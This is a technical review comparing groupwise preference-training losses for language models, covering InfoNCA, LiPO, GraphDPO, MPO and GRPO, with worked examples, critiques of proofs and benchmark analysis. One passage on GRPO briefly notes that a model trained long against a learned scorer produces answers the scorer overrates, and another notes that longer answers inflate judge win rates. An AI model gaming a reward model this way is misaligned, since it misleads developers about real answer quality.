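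The argument takes the rewards as given, so it needs no assumption about how people choose between responses. It does assume that the responses in the pool come from the reference model, which is not true of datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models.

InfoNCA has a very simple gradient: the model's share minus the target share. With $\alpha = 2$, the running example gives:

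| Reward | Target share | Push at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.676 | 0.426 up |
| 7 | 0.249 | 0.001 down |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.195 down |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.230 down |

The loss barely moves the second-best response, because its target is close to 0.25, where every response starts. The size and direction of the change depend on the temperature $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$ the target is 0.280 and the loss raises the response, while at $\alpha = 1$ the target is 0.118 and the loss lowers it. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss raises only the best response, and with two responses it becomes the DPO loss.

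Unlike with the set-sum loss, the pushes under InfoNCA reach zero at finite scores. This happens when every score equals $r_i/\alpha$ plus the same constant, because the shares then match their targets. (The loss there is 0.85 in this example, not zero as stated in the paper, because a cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of its target.) Duplicating a response in the pool doesn't change this solution, since both copies get a target share and the same scores still satisfy every condition. The solution also doesn't depend on the cutoff between good and bad responses.

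Because every target is above zero, InfoNCA sometimes raises a bad response's share. If the worst response's share fell to 0.01, the loss would push it back up towards 0.020. Gupta and colleagues consider this a flaw and argue that the method converges to the wrong point. They think it may be better to match the target to the trained model's probabilities than to the ratios between those probabilities and the reference model's.

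But the DPO derivation requires the ratio, and matching the probabilities directly would discard what the reference model contributes. The complaint applies more strongly to the reinforcement-learning objective itself, whose best model gives a response zero probability only if the reference model did. If a response is dangerous, a developer may want its probability as close to zero as possible, and then a target of 0.020 is too high. The developer would have to give the response a far lower reward or use a loss without a finite stopping point.

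InfoNCA shares DPO's indifference to the overall level of the scores, so chosen responses can still lose probability. Chen, He and colleagues designed a second loss, NCA, to prevent this. It judges one response at a time, by asking whether it came from the best model or the reference model:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[t_i\log\sigma\big(s(i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-s(i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term raises the score and the second lowers it. They balance when the strength $v(i)$ equals $K t_i$, which gives 2.70, 0.99, 0.22 and 0.08 in the example. The best response always has a target of at least $1/K$, so at the solution its strength is at least 1, and the model gives it at least as much probability as the reference model did. But the constant $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so NCA has to estimate it from the responses in the pool, and the estimate is crude when there are only four.

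Using the rewards brought a modest benefit in tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63, compared with 7.34 for ordinary DPO and 7.38 for DPO on all six pairs from the same four responses. In direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% of the time and NCA won 59.4%. But DPO with three pairs per prompt, which used the rewards only to order the responses, won 58.1%.

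### Using only the order

InfoNCA depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so its targets are affected by a judge's scoring habits, such as giving 9s freely and rarely going below 4. A ranking avoids this problem because it ignores the gaps. Rafailov and colleagues' Plackett-Luce version of DPO trains on a full ranking. With four equally strong responses, the initial pushes, averaged over the three picks that matter, are 0.250 up for the first, 0.139 up for the second, 0.028 down for the third and 0.361 down for the last. The last response gets the hardest push because it loses all three picks, while the third loses two and wins one.

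The pushes would be the same for any rewards in that order. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, object to this. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 describe a clear ranking, and labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 describe three nearly equal responses, but a ranking loss treats them alike. Their method, LiPO-λ, returns to pairs and gives each pair its own weight:

$$L = \sum_{i \text{ better than } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s(i)-s(j))}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

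The label $\psi_i$ is between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the response's rank by the model's *current* scores, with 1 for the highest. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. Its value for the top and bottom responses differs by a factor of 50 between the two lists above. The second factor is large when the model ranks the two responses far apart, especially if one of them is at the top. The weights come from search engines, where an error in the first few results matters more than one further down.

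If four responses have labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model already ranks them correctly, the pair of the best and the worst has about 35 times the weight of the pair of the two worst. If the model ranked them in exactly the reverse order, the factor would be 6.5, because the two worst responses would be at the top. At the first step every score is zero, so the ranks, and therefore the weights, depend on how the program breaks ties.

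Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt from a small language model. A larger model compared every pair, and a response's label was its average probability of winning. These labels suit the weights well, because when the larger model gives two responses about even odds against each other, they tend to get similar labels and the pair gets almost no weight in the loss. However, adding copies of one response changes the labels of the others, a weakness that Procaccia and colleagues identified in average win rates.

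In tests on summaries and dialogue, longer lists improved all three methods: DPO on all pairs, the Plackett-Luce loss and LiPO-λ. LiPO-λ improved the most and kept improving up to the longest lists. However, the larger model that produced the labels also chose which version of each trained model to keep, so some of the gain may reflect the larger model's particular preferences.

### Tiers instead of a full ranking

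A full ranking also has to put tied responses in some order. *Beyond Pairs*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), gives an example with eight computer programs written for one task. Two pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. A Plackett-Luce loss requires an order even for the three that pass none. At the start of training, it pushes the last of those three down nearly eight times as hard as the first, although both fail every test.

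Their method, GraphDPO, represents preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response that is worse. The loss compares each response with itself and all those its arrows point to:

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{v(i)}{v(i)+\sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} v(j)}.$$

It then averages $\ell_i$ over all the responses with at least one outgoing arrow. Tied responses have no arrow between them, so neither appears in the other's comparison. In the example, a perfect program is compared with the six below it, and a program that passes 60% is compared with the three that fail. The starting pushes are 0.171 up for each perfect program, 0.093 up for each partly correct one and 0.207 down for each failure.

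GraphDPO raises partly correct programs above the failures and lowers them relative to the perfect programs. A two-way split could not do both. Splitting at the mean pass rate would group the partly correct programs with the perfect ones, and accepting only perfect programs would group them with the failures.

With no ties, the graph is a chain, and the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by the number of picks. With two tiers, the loss is the one-against-all loss. With ties and more than two tiers, the loss splits a ranking into separate contests, so it has the same fault as all-pairs and one-against-all. Ma and colleagues' method gives the exact probability of a tiered ranking.

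Liu, Sun and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight responses per prompt. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 competition mathematics problems, and APPS programming tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Plackett-Luce ranking | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
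| Set-sum (MPO) | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

The first two columns provide no evidence that tiers help. Mathematics answers are either right or wrong, so GraphDPO reduces to one-against-all on these tasks. GraphDPO beats set-sum by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH-500, which fits the argument that set-sum neglects the weaker chosen responses.

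These columns do suggest that forcing an order on ties is harmful. The clearest case is a GSM8K experiment with two responses per prompt. When one response is right and the other wrong, GraphDPO and the Plackett-Luce loss are both ordinary DPO. They differ only when both responses are right or both are wrong, because GraphDPO ignores the pair and the Plackett-Luce loss still ranks one above the other. GraphDPO reached 88.8% accuracy and the Plackett-Luce loss 86.7%. The untrained model answers 81% of the test problems correctly, and at that accuracy at least 69% of pairs would be ties. Each method was run only once, but the gap grew to 3.7 points with four responses and was the same with eight.

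Only APPS has more than two tiers, and GraphDPO's lead was largest there. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra tiers, citing improvements over the untrained model of 16.8 points on prompts with two tiers, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on those with four or more. This evidence is weak because the last group has just 13 prompts and there are no matching figures for the other methods, which may also have improved most on those prompts. The counts are also inconsistent. The table puts 329 of 400 prompts in the two-tier group, but elsewhere the paper states that only 47% of prompts had two tiers or more. The two-tier group therefore seems to include over 200 prompts whose eight responses all scored the same. A direct test would be to train on APPS twice, once with all the tiers and once with the tiers merged into two.

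When all eight responses are wrong, tiers don't help because there is nothing to compare. GraphDPO can then add a reference solution as the best response. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 3.0 points with two responses per prompt but only by 0.3 with eight, where at least one response is usually correct already.

The graph could represent more than tiers. For example, it could omit the arrow between two programs that pass different tests, since they may not be comparable even if one passes more tests. None of the experiments uses such a graph, because the researchers rank programs by the fraction of tests passed. They also propose arrows with weights between 0 and 1 for uncertain comparisons, but have not tested them.

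### When a ranking is worth its noise

Suppose a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If four responses have true qualities spread evenly from 2 to 9, neighbours are 2.33 points apart, and the reward model puts two neighbours in the wrong order about 5% of the time. With sixteen responses over the same range, neighbours are 0.47 points apart, and the error rate rises to 37%. A longer ranking therefore contains many comparisons that are little better than chance, and a plain ranking loss doesn't distinguish them from the more reliable ones.

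Random errors would partly cancel across thousands of prompts, so a consistent bias is the greater danger. A reward model that slightly favours long answers will rarely put a long bad answer above a short good one, but it will usually prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Close comparisons therefore mostly teach the model being trained to write longer answers, and a full ranking includes all of these comparisons. A two-way split has the same problem only near the threshold, and W-MPO with absolute weights reduces it further.

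Several tiers suit programs graded by how many of a fixed set of tests they pass, because each count is a level and equal counts are explicit ties. If the gaps between a reward model's scores predict how often people agree with it, InfoNCA and LiPO-λ are suitable, because both treat small gaps as small differences. If the order is reliable but the numbers are not, as when a person carefully ranks four answers, Plackett-Luce uses the data better than either. For a long list from a noisy scorer, merging close scores into a few tiers is safer than trusting every position.

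### Choosing which responses to include

Training on every response takes a lot of compute when a model can generate dozens or hundreds for each prompt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit of MPO and suggest choosing the most informative subset. *AMPO* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, does this by selecting responses with extreme rewards. It also tries to cover the different kinds of response in the pool, using embeddings to measure how similar two texts are.

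The two criteria address separate problems. Extreme rewards give clear contrasts, but they are less reliable when the pool is large. If every response were equally good and the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of one point, the top score would be too high by about 1.0 points on average among four responses and about 2.5 among a hundred.

If twenty of the worst responses make the same mistake, choosing by reward alone could fill the whole rejected set with them, and the loss would penalize that mistake repeatedly and the others not at all. Selecting for coverage, by taking one response from each cluster, avoids this. It also keeps fluent but wrong answers in the training set when their rewards are too high to rank them among the very worst. The model may be most likely to write such answers.

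### How GRPO uses a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also trains on several responses to a prompt, but it is a reinforcement-learning method and contains no Bradley-Terry model. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model in training writes a group of responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the program computes each response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

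Training then raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the reference model keep training stable. For rewards of 9, 7, 4 and 2, the standard deviation is 2.69 and the advantages are 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30.

At the start of training, GRPO's update is nearly the same as that of SWEPO with the absolute deviation as a multiplier. SWEPO's weighted set-sum loss pushes the four responses up by 0.35, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.35, while GRPO, averaged over the group, pushes them up by 0.33, 0.14, −0.14 and −0.33. Both methods push each response in proportion to its score's signed deviation from the mean, but SWEPO divides by the average absolute deviation and GRPO by the standard deviation. With one right and one wrong answer, GRPO's advantages are 1 and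 −1, which give the same direction as DPO's first step. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (2025) examines the connection between these two methods.

The methods differ after the first step. In a groupwise contrast, the push depends on the strengths, so it shrinks once the chosen responses are well ahead. In GRPO, the advantages depend only on the rewards, but the sampled responses change as the model learns. Bad responses become rarer in the groups, and when every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero. GRPO needs fresh responses because, on a fixed dataset, a rejected response would keep the same negative advantage however unlikely it became, and only the update limit and the penalty could stop its probability from falling.

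The methods also emphasise different prompts. With eight answers marked right or wrong, the total upward push on the correct ones at the start is:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Set-sum | One-against-all | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.331 |

Only weights within the same column can be compared, since the learning rate can rescale each method. Set-sum gives most weight to prompts that the model usually gets wrong. GRPO gives most weight to prompts that the model gets right half the time, and similar weight to very hard and very easy ones.

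GRPO requires a number for each response, and any scorer can supply one. Gupta and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write that GRPO methods "only work with verifiable rewards", such as a program's check of a mathematical answer. DeepSeek's researchers used a trained reward model in the paper that introduced GRPO, and Gupta and colleagues ran it on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. It did poorly there, but they used a fixed set of responses written by other models, so the result is weak evidence about which kinds of reward GRPO can use. Verifiable rewards do have a practical advantage, because a model trained for long enough against a learned scorer tends to produce responses that the scorer overrates. The same risk applies to any groupwise loss whose labels come from a reward model, particularly if the developer keeps generating and scoring new responses during training.

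## Does theory show that more responses per prompt give better learning?

Gupta et al. and Leng et al. each give a mathematical argument that training on more responses per prompt helps. Gupta et al.'s argument has a gap that the set-sum loss cannot close, while Leng et al.'s is correct but applies only to the all-pairs loss. The older statistical theory of rankings shows more precisely how much an extra response can add.

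### A theorem about bias

Gupta and colleagues consider any measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. They define the bias as the gap between the trained model's average length and the average length of acceptable responses, with both averages taken over all prompts. Their theorem states that training on $k$ chosen and $k$ rejected responses per prompt gives an expected bias of at most

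$$\mathbb{E}\big[B^{(k)}\big] \le \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of length among the acceptable responses to any prompt. If that limit is 100 tokens, the bound is 100 tokens for one chosen response, 50 for four and 25 for sixteen.

The theorem assumes that the responses are independent samples and that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. The proof has four steps:

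1. For one prompt, take the average length of the $k$ chosen responses. Because they are independent samples of acceptable responses, this average has the right expected value and a variance of at most $\sigma_{\max}^2/k$.
2. A random quantity's average distance from its mean is never more than its standard deviation, here $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{k}$.
3. Averaging over prompts keeps the error within this limit.
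4. The trained model's average length equals the average length of the chosen responses, so the limit applies to the model too.

The first three steps are standard statistics. The proof gives no argument for the fourth, and the set-sum loss does not make it true. The assumption about the model's capacity doesn't justify the step either, because a model that can represent a distribution won't necessarily learn it from a given loss.

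Suppose that half of the acceptable responses to every prompt have 100 tokens and half have 300, so the average is 200. A model that writes only the short ones and almost never writes a rejected response has a set-sum loss close to zero for any group with at least one short chosen response. Its bias is 100 tokens, and a larger $k$ doesn't reduce it. Gupta and colleagues' corollary, that the bias approaches zero as $k$ grows, is therefore false for this model.

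An NLL term on the chosen responses can close the gap in principle. For a single prompt, this term is lowest when the model writes only the chosen responses, each equally often, which also makes the set-sum loss zero. A model that fits every prompt this closely reproduces the average of its chosen responses. But training on the NLL term alone has the same result, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a set loss to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Leng and colleagues also divide each response's NLL term by its length, which changes the result. With one chosen response of 100 tokens and one of 300, their version is lowest when the model writes the short one 75% of the time, which gives an average length of 150 tokens instead of 200.

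The proof doesn't use rejected responses, so the bound would be the same without them. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless introduce the theorem with the claim that "the more accepted and rejected samples you have, the lower the bias, provably".

The assumption of independent samples also fails in their on-policy experiments, which keep the two highest-reward responses out of five. Suppose people don't care about length, but the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with it. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the top two of five responses are on average 25 tokens longer than a typical response. The top two of ten are 38 tokens longer, so generating more responses per prompt makes the length bias worse.

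The part of the theory that holds is that the average of $k$ independent draws has an expected error of at most $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. This bound applies to any training method that makes the model reproduce the average of its chosen responses, which the set-sum loss does not do by itself.

### Less noise from averaging over pairs

Leng and colleagues compare the all-pairs loss with DPO on one random pair per prompt. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the gradient of the DPO loss when the program draws one chosen and one rejected response at random from a group. Let $g_{\text{AP}}$ be the gradient of the all-pairs loss for the same group. The all-pairs loss averages over every pair, so $g_{\text{AP}}$ is exactly the expected value of $g_{\text{pair}}$ for that group. Over all groups, the two gradients therefore have the same mean $\mu$, and

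$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{AP}}-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{AP}}\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $g_{\text{pair}}-\mu$ as the sum of $g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{AP}}$ and $g_{\text{AP}}-\mu$, then squaring and averaging. The cross term averages to zero because, within each group, $g_{\text{pair}}$ equals $g_{\text{AP}}$ on average. The squared difference between $g_{\text{pair}}$ and $g_{\text{AP}}$ can't be negative, so the all-pairs gradient never has the larger variance. This is an example of the Rao-Blackwell method, which improves an estimate by averaging out a random choice that carries no information.

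In the running example, A and B are chosen, with strengths 4 and 1, and C and D are rejected, with strengths 2 and 1. A random pair of one chosen and one rejected response pushes B up by 0.667 if it contains B and C, by 0.5 if it contains B and D, and not at all if it is one of the two pairs that contain A. The average is 0.292, which is the push that all-pairs gives B every time.

The result compares two gradients for the same model and the same groups. It does not show that all-pairs training produces a better final model, since both methods minimise the same expected loss and random pairs only make the gradient noisier. It also does not account for the extra compute that all-pairs training needs, since a step on a group of sixteen responses processes eight times as many responses as a step on one pair.

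As supporting evidence, Leng and colleagues report that gradients were smaller and had fewer large spikes in all-pairs training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model than in random-pair training. They caution that gradient size does not directly estimate variance. The difference in average squared size would equal the variance removed if both methods had used the same model parameters at each step, but the two runs produced different models, so their mean gradients also differed.

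The argument doesn't extend to the other groupwise losses, because their gradients are not averages of pair gradients. In the example, set-sum pushes A harder than B, while random pairs on average push B harder. If the two sets are the same size, though, set-sum, mean-margin and one-against-all push in the same direction as all-pairs at the first step, when all strengths are equal. The noise reduction therefore applies to all four losses at the start, but it stays exact only for all-pairs as the scores separate.

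The argument also doesn't cover DPO trained on only the best and worst responses. Once the rewards are known, that pair is fixed, so there is no noise from random pair selection to remove. The average gradient differs from that of all-pairs too. If A has the highest reward and D the lowest, DPO pushes A up and D down by 0.2 each and ignores B and C. The label on this pair may be more reliable, because the reward gap is as wide as possible. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether all-pairs does better.

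### How much information is in a ranking?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study how accurately a reward model can be estimated from rankings. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, and that labelers rank $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts according to the Plackett-Luce model. The features could come from a language model with its last layer removed, so training only has to find the weights.

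They compare two ways of finding the weights. One maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both recover the true weights as the number of prompts grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a fixed $K$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

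This rate is in terms of the number of prompts, and neither bound improves with longer rankings. The bound for the whole-ranking method contains an extra factor of $K^2$, so going from four responses to eight would quadruple it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute this factor to a loose proof. They treat $K$ as a small constant because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven items.

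They also prove that the whole-ranking method has lower variance for large $n$. The difference is modest when all the responses are equally strong. Splitting rankings into pairs then requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision with four responses, and 14% more with nine. InstructGPT's rankings each had between four and nine responses, so on this calculation OpenAI lost little precision by using pairs.

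For each group size, the table gives the number of separate pairwise judgements, each on two new responses, that would determine the weights equally well. These numbers come from the same calculation and assume equal strengths, responses whose features vary independently, and a loss that uses the exact probability of the label.

| Responses in the group | Best one marked | Half chosen, half rejected | Full ranking | Pairs in the group |
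|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 28 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 25.2 | 120 |

A full ranking of $K$ responses contains as much information as $2(K - 1 - \tfrac12 - \dots - \tfrac1K)$ separate pairwise judgements. This number grows roughly in proportion to $K$, while the number of pairs grows with $K^2$. A ranking of sixteen responses has 120 pairs but only about as much information as 25 separate judgements, because the pairs all come from the same sixteen noisy impressions.

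Marking only the best response is worth $2(1-\tfrac1K)$ judgements, which is less than two however large the group is. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) similarly finds that larger sets don't give a faster rate of learning than pairs when a learner repeatedly chooses $k$ items and sees only a winner, drawn by Luce's rule.

Set labels do much better. An even split of sixteen responses is worth 14.1 judgements, more than half as much as the full ranking. But these figures are for the clean-split probability. Set-sum is not the probability of a set label, so Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's results for rankings don't apply to it.

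### When splitting into pairs gives the wrong scores

In statistics, rank-breaking means splitting rankings into pairs. Fang and colleagues give the example of a judge who ranks item 2 first and item 3 second, and leaves items 1 and 4 unordered below them. This ranking gives five pairs, in which item 2 beats items 1, 3 and 4, and item 3 beats items 1 and 4. The pairs may depend on one another, but a statistician can still fit a Bradley-Terry model as if they were independent.

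For a full ranking this recovers the right scores, because Plackett-Luce gives each pair its Bradley-Terry probability. The dependence affects only the precision. It also works for Fang and colleagues' example, although the pair of items 1 and 4 is missing. When a judge picks one of two items while both are still in the pool, the odds of picking one over the other equal the ratio of their strengths, regardless of earlier picks. The judge had picked neither item 1 nor item 4 when the recorded ranking stopped, so leaving out that pair favours neither item.

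A split into chosen and rejected sets also leaves out pairs in which both responses are chosen, and this does distort the scores. Take the earlier case of a judge who ranks A, B and C with strengths 4, 1 and 1, and a developer who marks the top two as chosen. The judge places A above B in 80% of rankings, but the developer sees this comparison only when A and B are on opposite sides of the split:

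- A is above B and both are chosen in 33.3% of rankings. A is chosen and B rejected in 46.7%.
- B is above A and both are chosen in 13.3% of rankings. B is chosen and A rejected in 6.7%.

The recorded pairs favour A by 7 to 1, so the all-pairs loss fits a ratio of 7. When B comes first, A usually comes second, so both are in the chosen set and B's win over A is not recorded. When A comes first, B is less likely to come second, so A's win is more likely to be recorded. The true ratio is 4, which the all-pairs loss exaggerates less than set-sum does with its ratio of 13. More prompts would not correct either error.

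### More responses or more prompts?

Gupta and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether a developer should spend a fixed budget on more responses per prompt or on more prompts, because it doesn't include the number of prompts. They favour more responses. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, MPO with a quarter of the training data beat DPO with half of it on length-controlled win rate.

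Suppose that acceptable lengths vary by 100 tokens (one standard deviation) among responses to the same prompt, and that the prompts' averages vary by 200. The developer can afford 16,000 chosen responses and wants to estimate the overall average length:

| | Bound in the theorem | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 prompts, one chosen response each | 100 tokens | 1.8 tokens |
| 2,000 prompts, eight chosen responses each | 35 tokens | 4.5 tokens |

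The theorem's bound is better with eight responses per prompt, but the estimate itself is better with one. The bound doesn't account for the fact that errors on different prompts largely cancel in an overall average. New prompts also reduce the error from the choice of prompts, which extra responses to the same prompts can't do.

A similar calculation applies to the noise in the gradient. Let $M$ be the number of responses that the developer can process in one training step. The variance of a random pair's gradient has three parts: $\tau^2$ from the choice of prompt, $\rho^2$ from the separate effects of the two responses, and $\kappa^2$ from their particular combination. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the gradient for the whole step has these variances:

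| Source of noise | One pair per prompt | All pairs, $G$ responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $2\tau^2/M$ | $G\tau^2/M$ |
| Separate effects of responses | $2\rho^2/M$ | $2\rho^2/M$ |
| Combination of responses | $2\kappa^2/M$ | $4\kappa^2/(GM)$ |

With groups of sixteen, the first part is eight times as large as with pairs, and the third is one eighth as large. When both methods process the same number of responses, groups therefore reduce the noise only if $\kappa^2$ is more than eight times $\tau^2$. This doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues' result, because they hold the number of prompts fixed, so the groupwise method processes more responses.

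This calculation assumes that a label is equally informative in a group of any size. If the labels come from a noisy ranking of the group, larger groups have an advantage. Sixteen responses make eight separate pairs, which are worth eight judgements, but a single even split of the sixteen is worth 14.1 because each response is ranked against fifteen others instead of one. Larger groups can have the same advantage when the labels come from a reward model's scores, if the model's errors are independent from one response to the next.

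Many developers already have groups of scored responses, so using more of them per prompt requires only more computation. But ranking sixteen long answers takes a person far more work than comparing two, so counting each ranking as one label would understate the work that groups require. If good prompts are scarce, as with difficult mathematics problems that have checked answers, extra responses may be the only data the developer can add.

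More data of either kind can still leave gaps in what the comparisons cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four possible responses in which the choice that looks best under the usual reward model has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the optimum, however large $n$ is. They fix this by lowering the estimated reward of responses that are poorly represented in the data, which makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They think the penalty for moving away from the reference model serves a similar purpose. Extra responses fill gaps in coverage only if they differ from those already in the group, so sixteen similar answers to one prompt may cover little more than two would.

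## Does groupwise training beat pairwise training in experiments?

Gupta et al. and Leng et al. both report that training on groups beats training on pairs. A fair test changes only the number of responses per prompt and the loss that combines them. If the groupwise method also gets better labels, its higher score may come from the labels. By this standard, the MPO experiments on a fixed dataset are reasonable tests of the loss, but those on newly generated responses are poor ones. The GroupDPO experiments are the best controlled. They show a clear advantage over DPO trained on random pairs for two of the three models, and a much smaller one over DPO trained on the best and worst responses.

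### What AlpacaEval 2 measures

Most of the evidence for MPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own, and the win rate is the average preference for the tested model. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate just by writing more.

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to remove this effect. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long.

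Suppose a model wins half its comparisons, and in each one its extra length adds 0.4 to its score on the logistic scale. Without the 0.4, it would win about 40% of the time ($\sigma(-0.4)$). A model that writes shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo usually has a higher length-controlled win rate than raw win rate.

Small differences on this benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better than another. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

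### MPO on a fixed dataset

Gupta and colleagues first train on UltraFeedback's existing responses, four per prompt. They start from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning on chat data but no preference training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, which has harder user questions and also uses an AI judge.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, Arena-Hard |
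|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| DPO on all six pairs | 14.9 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| MPO, one chosen against k rejected | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

Several other rows in the paper's table are footnoted as coming from the SimPO paper. The DPO row has no such footnote, so Gupta and colleagues apparently trained this baseline themselves on the same data, which makes it the best comparison in the paper.

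MPO leads DPO by 1.8 points on Mistral and 1.5 on Llama. Each lead is about as large as the standard error of a single score, although seeing a lead on both models strengthens the evidence. W-MPO's leads of 3.7 and 3.2 points are more convincing. On Arena-Hard, however, neither method is more than half a point ahead of DPO on either model. If groupwise training improved answers in general, some of the gain should have appeared there too.

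The middle rows suggest that using more responses is not enough by itself to raise scores. DPO on all six pairs and InfoNCA both use all four responses, yet both score below DPO on one pair, with both models and on both benchmarks. Chen, He and colleagues found that InfoNCA scored above DPO on MT-Bench with a Mistral model, so the result may depend on the benchmark or on how carefully each team tuned each method.

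Training on one chosen response against several rejected ones also does worse than DPO on Mistral and only slightly better on Llama. The labels may be the reason. If the rejected set contains all three remaining responses, it includes the second-best, which may be a good answer. DPO on all six pairs has a related weakness, since it trains on comparisons between the two best responses and between the two worst, which a judge is most likely to get wrong. The all-pairs loss leaves out both because it compares only chosen responses with rejected ones.

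### Better labels as well as more responses

The paper's largest gains come from on-policy training, where Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scores five new responses per prompt and MPO trains on the top two and the bottom two. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, MPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, compared with the 40.3% listed for DPO. Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, MPO reaches 28.2% and DPO 26.8%.

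These DPO figures come from Meng, Xia and Chen's SimPO paper. Their pipeline also samples five responses to each prompt, but it scores them with PairRM, a ranking model of 0.4 billion parameters. Skywork's model is about twenty times as large. MPO therefore had better labels as well as more responses, and the table can't separate their effects.

Meng and colleagues' own results show how much the labels matter. They repeated the Llama experiment with labels from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, still training on one pair per prompt. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, which cuts MPO's lead from 8.7 points to 0.8. The raw win rates are 47.5% for DPO and 50.6% for MPO. On Arena-Hard, however, MPO scored 46.2 and DPO with ArmoRM scored only 35.2. Training on groups could explain that gap, but ArmoRM and Skywork's model also score responses differently, and these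 Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length.

SimPO, which trains on a single pair without a reference model, reached 53.7% with ArmoRM, compared with 49.0% for MPO and 52.1% for W-MPO. Gupta and colleagues took most of their baselines from the SimPO paper but left SimPO out of the offline and on-policy tables. Their only comparison with SimPO is in a separate chart, where a variant of MPO that also has no reference model does better.

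Length accounts for much of the gain on Mistral. MPO's raw win rate is 4.5 points above the copied DPO figure, but its length-controlled win rate is only 1.4 points above. Training DPO on the best and worst of the same five responses, using the same Skywork scores, would have been a decisive test and taken little extra work.

W-MPO and MPO share a starting model and a reward model in the on-policy experiments. With weighting, the length-controlled win rate rises from 49.0% to 52.1% on Llama and from 28.2% to 29.5% on Mistral. Both methods are groupwise, so this comparison doesn't test groupwise training against pairwise training. The gain is also hard to interpret, because the weights in the printed code are so small that the two losses should be almost identical. Either the experiments used other settings, or two runs of nearly the same method can differ by three points.

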